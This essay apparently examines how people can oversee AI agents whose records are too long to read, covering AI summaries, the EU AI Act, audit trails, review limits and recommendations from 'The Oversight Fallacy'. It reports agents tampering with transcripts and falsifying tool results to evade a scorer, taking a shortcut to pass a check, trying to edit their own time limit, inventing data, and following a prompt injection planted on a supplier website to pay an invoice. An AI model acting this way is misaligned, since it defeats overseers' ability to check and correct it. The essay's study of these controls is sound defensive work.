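| New arguments listed afterward | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Self-rated learning, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent with the tool | 5.5 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

The effect sizes for the top two rows are close to zero (f = 0.04 and 0.02, where 0.25 counts as moderate). But the experiment was designed to detect moderate effects and could have missed small ones. The averages and their standard errors are compatible with chatbot users listing anywhere from 0.4 fewer to 0.8 more new arguments. The chatbot users also spent longer on the task, while those in the garden experiments spent less time than the searchers. If shallow learning comes from saving effort, it wouldn't appear in a group that saved no effort. Most people have also already heard the arguments about school uniforms, so there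 was less to learn from either tool.

*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) used less familiar topics. Twenty students had ten minutes to learn how the internet works and ten minutes to learn how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. They could use their notes when they wrote an essay afterward, so the essay tested their ability to put the material together more than their memory of it. Two outside experts graded the essays and found no broad difference between the tools, but with 20 students the study could detect only a large difference.

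AI summaries can convey facts better than texts written by people. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a blog post by experts or a ChatGPT summary. The summary's readers answered more factual questions correctly. A second experiment, with about 1,900 people and Wikipedia articles for comparison, found the same. In the first experiment, however, the researchers had given ChatGPT the five test questions and their answers before it wrote the summary, so that it would cover them. The result therefore shows how well AI prose conveys facts that someone has already decided matter, whereas Ruth's trouble is with questions nobody thought of. In the larger experiment, politically slanted summaries also improved recall, so a reader can do well on a test of facts after reading a biased account.

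Readers do much worse on factual questions when repeated condensing has removed facts from the text. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay experiment, people who read the original article answered 81 percent of the questions correctly, while those who read the version after 100 relays answered 42 percent correctly. The second group rated their text as less sufficient, so they seem to have sensed that something was missing. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a finding that skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary omitted details they would have used.

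The evidence from education is more favorable to AI. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, which found that language models generally improved students' achievement. But a student who works through problems with a chatbot does more than Ruth does on Monday mornings.

These experiments mostly tested how well people answer questions and give reasons. None of them asked people to predict what an AI system would do or to choose a way of changing it, the tests that matter most for steering agents. I think a good summary can teach people the facts someone selected for it, but people who do less work with those facts learn less beyond them.

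### Whether Ruth's position is new

Someone who thinks deference has replaced comprehension can still grant that each decision to defer was sensible. Ruth has no time for transcripts, so she relies on the page. Dana relies on flags, and the engineers who maintain the agents rely on an AI's analysis of what went wrong. Hardwig's argument would support each of them. But the staff may then be unable to pass the four tests, even if they pool everything they know. The problem could also grow, because the page is useful to Ruth thanks to her twenty years in accounts, and her successor may have spent those years reading summaries. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested a short-term version of this concern with reading-comprehension problems. One group could use GPT-5 for five problems but not for the next three, while the other group worked alone throughout.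 The title states the paper's overall conclusion, but an effect within one session is weak evidence about a career.

But managers have always depended on reports. A finance director with 300 clerks saw few invoices, and would have learned little about the department by reading more of them. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public decision-makers can't avoid relying on experts, that experts also rely on each other, and that demanding individual mastery of complex fields is no solution. Leaving out detail can also help people understand. No single transcript shows that late payments have fallen, and Ruth needs to know this to decide whether to give agents more work. On this view, she understands the department at the level where she makes decisions, and can leave invoice 4471 to Dana. Willard concedes that deferring to authorities tends to close off debate.

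Both arguments leave out what happens when Ruth doubts a sentence. Suppose two managers have identical pages. One can open the 31 held invoices, has an afternoon a month to do so, and can have the page corrected. The other can only ask the AI whether it is sure. Whatever the page contains, the first manager has better grounds for trusting it.

This third position seems closest to right, with two reservations. First, a person can check an account without understanding its subject. Ruth could confirm every sentence on her page and still not foresee what an agent would do with a planted instruction. Checking does tend to produce understanding, though, because to test a sentence she has to work out what the records would contain if it were false. Second, access to the records probably does little for people's understanding unless they use it. Melumad and Yun's participants learned less from AI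 summaries even when the summaries came with web links.

### How AI readers differ from human staff

A large bank has at least as many employees as Anthropic has agents (30,000), and its executives also rely on reports, but an executive who doubts a report can ask the person who did the work. Each employee knows part of the bank's work at first hand, and some complain, gossip, resign or talk to journalists. Agents may raise concerns much less often. In the Hugging Face incident, none of the agents involved alerted a person.

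In a traditional finance department, the clerk, the auditor, the bank and the supplier keep separate records and want different things, so an error usually has to get past someone with a reason to object. If copies of one model pay the invoices, review the payments and write Ruth's page, the same mistake about what counts as authorization can pass through all three steps. Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope, because their errors were strongly correlated in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. People in human organizations also share errors, since they attend the same training and fear the same boss, and managers soften bad news for their superiors because their promotions depend on it. An AI reader has no promotion to protect, but its training may have rewarded it for telling people what they like to hear.

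An employee who falsifies a report knows they could lose their job or be taken to court. A company can't punish a model in any comparable way, so a person has to answer for the report, and that person may be Ruth, who never saw the records. But Ruth's company can question a model in a way it couldn't question an employee. It could give the same transcripts to fifty fresh copies, word the question differently each time, and see which conclusions change. This test can expose an answer that depends on the wording, as the Hugging Face investigators' estimates of interest in tampering did, but not a mistake that all the copies make.

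Reports about agents may also go out of date faster, because agents that run around the clock work about four times as many hours as people on a 40-hour week. More importantly, a company can replace the model behind all its agents overnight. A manager who has learned over several years how her clerks behave can expect most of them to behave similarly next month, but what Ruth has learned about her agents may not apply to the next model.

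### With and without a source text

Suppose the company replaces its agents with a system that doesn't reason in words, and a second AI studies the system's internal computation and writes an explanation afterward. Ruth could receive the same sentence as before, that the system paid invoice 4471 because the supplier's website told customers to settle first. With the old agents, she could open the transcript and find both the website's text and the agent's statement that it was following that text. She might still find the website's text in the new system's log, but no written reasoning would connect it to the payment.

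The company could still test the explanation by running the new system on the same invoice without the website's instruction and seeing whether it still paid. This test also works on readable agents, and would even show if a written reason had nothing to do with the payment. With a readable system, the company could also check the explanation against the records, which it can't do with an opaque one.

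An explanation can also be useful when there is no source text to compare it with. Skilled people often can't put into words how they do their work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had models write down experts' unspoken knowledge and then used these accounts to answer questions. The accounts drawn from experts' conversations led to better answers than the experts' own explanations when the models were strong enough, but to worse answers with a weak model. In the main analysis, GPT-4o wrote the accounts, used them to answer the questions and graded the answers, so it may have favored accounts written in its own style. Even an account that leads to good answers may be wrong about how the expert reached them. Ruth would find such an account useful for predicting what the system will do, but it would be a poor basis for deciding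 what the system did on one particular afternoon.

The source text is most useful when the question is about a single past event that nobody can repeat. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't rerun the model behind most of the attack, so without the agents' written reasoning they would have had little evidence to refute a fluent but false account of the motive.

A source text can also be valuable to someone who rarely uses it. Suppose Ruth's page has 20 new claims each week, each linked to its evidence, and she checks three at random. If one claim is false every week, and she recognizes it when she checks it, she has a 15 percent chance of catching it in any given week and an 80 percent chance of catching at least one within ten weeks. She can't rely on these checks to stop a particular payment, but she would probably learn within ten weeks that the page is unreliable.

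The advantage shrinks if the false claims are about what didn't happen, because no link can lead to the missing evidence. It also shrinks if Ruth can't understand the passage she opens. If it were as cryptic as some messages on the Hugging Face agents' board, she would probably ask an AI to explain it, and would then be comparing one AI-written text with another. Experiments over thousands of runs may be more informative than any transcript about how agents usually behave, and they work equally well on opaque systems.

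The advantage also disappears if the company doesn't keep the records. If it deletes transcripts after 30 days and Ruth first doubts a page in the sixth week, she can't check that page any better than she could if the system were opaque.

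## Rules and designs that match the volume of records to the people who read them

A law could stop Ruth's company from deleting transcripts after 30 days at very little cost to the company. The 1,300 transcripts in the earlier example contain about 16 gigabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Reading them would take one person a hundred working years, so a law that required companies to read their records could cost them more than the agents save. Lawmakers have mostly required only record-keeping.

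### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has special rules for high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, and AI for sensitive purposes on a list in the Act, such as screening job applicants. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. Four articles deal with records and oversight:

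| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

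The deployer's duty to monitor is the closest of these to a duty to read. If Ruth's company used an agent to screen job applicants, it would have to monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. But the Act doesn't specify what share of the records a person must look at, and the company could perhaps comply by using an AI reader and a weekly page like Ruth's. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, but they don't have to include the agent's written reasoning, so a log could show that the agent rejected an applicant but not why.

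The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the log must identify who checked. This duty is practical because each match takes little time to check.

None of the four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products. The European Union said that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies often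 replace the models behind their agents, and those agents could lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

The amendments also let the AI Office, the EU's own AI regulator, order some companies to keep any data it needs for an assessment and to explain their systems. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

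Even so, the four articles would probably not have applied to either of the main cases discussed here. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system's release, which is what OpenAI's agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face.

It is also unclear how a regulator would establish that oversight is effective, as Article 14 requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which are expensive because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A checklist could confirm that Ruth's company has named an overseer, and an experiment could plant errors to test whether that person catches them. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary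 competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention time to read, although the "necessary support" it also requires could include that.

### Privacy policies and the crash of 2010

Website privacy policies are an earlier example of companies publishing text faster than people can read it. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an average American would need 244 hours a year, or six full working weeks, to read every visited website's privacy policy once. A typical policy at a popular site had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read, and the average person visited roughly 1,460 sites a year. Skimming the policies would still take 154 hours.

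Each company asked for only ten minutes of a person's time, which is reasonable, but nobody was responsible for the total. The same could happen within a company if each team designs its agent to send people one short, clear report a day.

Unread policies have still had some effect, because regulators can compare them with what companies do. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Snapchat of collecting location data from Android users after promising in its privacy policy not to. The case didn't depend on many users having read the promise. But a policy is a short list of promises, and the regulator needed to find only one that the company had broken.

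Records of events take more work, as US regulators found after May 6, 2010. That afternoon, share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' value moments before. The regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out nearly five months later. Exchanges and brokers had recorded the trading in separate systems, and regulators had no quick way to follow one customer's orders across all of them.

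In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the securities industry to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks each order from the customer to the final trade. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database receives hundreds of billions of events on a typical day, and regulators search it with software.

The searches have produced results that people could hardly have reached by reading. When shares in the video game retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff found that the number of accounts trading them each day rose from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 within the month. They also found that only a small part of the buying came from investors who had bet against the company and were trying to limit their losses, although a popular theory held that these purchases had driven the price up. In 2022 the SEC credited the audit trail with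 helping to uncover a front-running scheme worth about $47 million, in which an employee of an asset manager allegedly told an outside trader about large orders in advance.

But the GameStop report took about nine months, longer than the report on the 2010 crash. The two inquiries covered different things, so the comparison is a poor measure of the database, but it suggests that finding the records was only part of the work. The audit trail also leaves out futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date), although the 2010 report traced the crash to a large sale of them.

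Agent transcripts would be harder to search than the audit trail. Every entry in the trail has the same fields, such as a time, a price and a customer, so a program can count accounts exactly. A transcript has no field that records whether an agent mistook a website's text for an order from its employer.

### Limits on how much people have to review

A company can also slow its agents down until people can keep up. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, which can differ by level of risk. When the load goes over the limit, the system has to delay work, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A rough formula gives the number of agents that a team can oversee:

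agents = reviewers × reviews per reviewer per day ÷ items per agent per day

Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and people can do this well for five hours a day. Each reviewer can then handle 30 items a day, and a team of four can handle 120. If each agent produces six items a day that need review, the company can run 20 agents. If a new model doubles each agent's output, the limit falls to ten agents, unless a smaller share of that output needs review.

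Under such a limit, output can grow only as fast as review does. At the software company that doubled its pull requests per person, each reviewer's load roughly doubled too. If the company had kept that load constant, it would have produced about half as much. A company will find that hard to accept if its competitors have no such limit.

Reid and colleagues report no trial of this control, but medical laboratories have worked under a similar rule for decades. US federal rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides a day for signs of cervical cancer. A slide counts as half if a machine picks out the parts to look at. Congress tightened regulation of these laboratories in 1988, after the press reported that overworked technicians were missing cancers. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that a technician judged negative, which works much like an elusion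 test. So regulators can limit how much people read and adjust the limit for help from a machine, though a slide is a much more standard unit of work than a transcript.

A company could get around a limit on agents' work by having them bundle ten actions into one item, or by classifying more of the work as low-risk. Even within the limit, reviewers could approve everything without looking. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long people spend on each item and how many planted errors they catch. They also suggest having reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, why it happened, and where someone could have stepped in. This tests reviewers' understanding more directly than counting the errors they catch. If reviewers did badly, the company could lower the limit until they improved.

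### Human review for actions that can't be undone

Another way to reduce the load is to send people only the decisions where a mistake would be hard to repair. In the scheme Reid and colleagues describe, automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People review actions that are irreversible, have a high impact, affect outsiders, are new to the system, or leave the agent unsure.

In Ruth's department, reviewing all 1,200 weekly payments at ten minutes each would take 200 hours, the weekly work of five full-time employees. If people checked only payments to new suppliers or changed bank accounts, and there were 60 of those, it would take ten hours. The other 1,140 payments would go out without waiting, so the checks would cause little delay overall. But any fixed rule misses problems that the people who wrote it did not foresee, and under this one nobody would have looked at the payment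 for invoice 4471 if it went to an old supplier whose bank account had not changed.

The review must also be able to stop the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next, from an advisory review, which may record a rejection but leaves the agent free to proceed. Both produce the same log entry. A company can test which one it has by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether the agent still carries it out.

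It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. The Anthropic agent that deleted other people's jobs apparently believed that it was deleting only its own, so it might not have asked for review if the decision had been left to it. Harm can also build up from steps that look minor. Posting a message in a shared package store is easy to undo, but the attack on Hugging Face grew out of such messages. A mistake stays reversible only if someone notices it in time, so this design still depends on monitoring the actions that people don't review.

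### Plans approved before work begins

A plan is short, and a person can read it before anything has gone wrong. The agent has to wait for approval, but only once, and the earlier figures from Claude Code suggest that people take plans more seriously than commands.

But an agent can fail to follow a good plan. In the invoice case, the plan was to pay only invoices with a purchase order. Dana would have approved that plan, and the agent would still have paid invoice 4471.

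In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a subtler case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result, and a plan to "compare average speeds with the light on and off" would not have revealed it.

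Someone could prevent this by writing a more detailed plan, but they would then be doing more of the work themselves. Members of the laboratory argued over how much of the method to give the agent, partly because very detailed instructions would include the solution they were supposed to be testing. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but used more tokens with detailed ones.

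A company can also make the plan binding. Reid and colleagues describe a setup in which an agent writes a program instead of handling the data itself. Separate software then runs the program and blocks any transfer of data to an unauthorized destination. They recommend this to prevent leaks of private data, but the same idea would suit invoices. A program that paid only matched invoices would not have read the supplier's website or followed its instructions. This works when someone can specify the task in advance, which isn't possible when an agent is investigating a software fault, because the steps depend on what it finds.

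### Shorter and fewer messages

Agents can produce a long record even for a simple question. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read. Limiting the number or length of messages would shorten such a record.

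The Hugging Face incident shows the risk of limiting length alone. Because the message board limited the length of entries, agents split up their files and compressed their messages, which made the record as a whole harder to follow.

Fixed forms are more promising, because they limit what a message contains as well as its length. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to a conference in Sydney. In a free-text request, nothing shows that the departure airport is missing, so the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong city. On a form, the empty airport field prompts the booking agent to stop and ask. A person can also check a form much faster than a paragraph. However, the forms take work to design, and stopping to ask questions occasionally causes delays.

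The evidence for forms is indirect. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including agents withholding information and not asking questions. They don't report how many of these failures forms would prevent, or whether people understand a system better when its agents use forms. A form also has no place for what its designer didn't expect, and in the earlier tests of ledgers, fixed sections lost details that prose kept.

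Agents can also mislead each other through files, which a limit on messages would not prevent. In 2025, an agent in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, the second agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

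Agents may try to get around a limit, too. Passi and Singh recall that an early research agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, tried to edit the code that set a time limit on its experiments. Limits therefore need to be in software that the agent can't change. Rewarding agents during training for brief or readable messages might also teach them to move the important content somewhere else. Reid and colleagues advise keeping legibility scores out of training.

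### What *The Oversight Fallacy* recommends

Passi and Singh think that companies rely too much on giving users a pause button or an approval prompt. To use a pause button well, a person has to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Otherwise the person mainly serves to take the blame when something goes wrong. They make three recommendations to the companies that build agents:

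- Let users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning behind it.
- Give users practical controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and explain what each control does.
- Show people the information they need for their particular task, instead of everything.

One of the biologists in the study gave a good example of useful information. His agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, he knew at a glance that something was wrong. But the agent could number every video frame off by one, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and the plot would still look plausible.

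Their other recommendations are for the organizations that use agents:

- Secure the right to see records after an incident and to have outsiders review them, and agree in advance on how long to keep the records.
- Give the people responsible for oversight the time, training and expertise to do it, along with the authority to stop an agent.
- Set up review by teams and by the organization as a whole, so that oversight doesn't rest on individual users.

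The recommendations for organizations seem stronger. An agreement on how long to keep transcripts would solve Ruth's problem, which is that the company has deleted them by the time she doubts a page. Paying for reviewers' time directly addresses the shortage of it. The clickable results resemble the linked checklists in the Magentic-UI studies, which didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Passi and Singh haven't tested their recommendations, and the detailed examples come from one laboratory whose staff examine agents' methods as their job. People with less expertise or patience may benefit less from the same tools.

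Showing people only what they need is a sensible way to design a screen, but someone has to decide what to leave out. The full record has to remain available for questions that nobody expected.

### What unread records are good for

Records can be useful even if hardly anyone reads them, partly because people behave better when they think someone might check. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 percent to certainty, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Since the effect came from the greater chance of being checked, a record that everyone knows will stay unread should deter very little.

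AI agents can respond to the possibility of a reader as well. In the Hugging Face incident, a scorer that didn't exist deterred agents from submitting the answers they had calculated, but it also led them to look for ways around it, including tampering with their transcripts. A company that relies on this deterrent should store the records where its agents can't reach them.

Records are also useful for questions that come up years later. The 2010 report on the stock-market crash focused on one large seller. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing huge orders that he meant to cancel. A whistleblower had helped them by analyzing old trading data. Economists still disagree about how much Sarao's orders mattered, but he pleaded guilty in 2016, and the case would have been far harder to make without that data. The AI Act's six-month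 minimum for keeping records would have been much too short. The AI Office can order companies to retain data, but this helps only if someone becomes suspicious before the companies delete it.

Old transcripts may become more useful as AI readers improve. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI readers helped find falsified tool results that people would have been unlikely to find by hand. Next year, a company could have a better model reread this year's records with new questions. That would be too late to prevent any harm done this year, but it could reveal habits the agents still have.

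Unread records do little to guide current decisions, since a manager can't act this week on something that an investigator may find in five years. They can also give false comfort if a board hears that the company logs everything and assumes that someone reads the logs.

These benefits are a good reason not to shorten the record. Storage is cheap, and a detail that looks useless now may help answer a later question. Reviewers' time is scarce, so companies should limit how much agents do without review and how much they send to people. The invoice agent could write any amount about the supplier's website, as long as it couldn't pay until someone had approved the exception.
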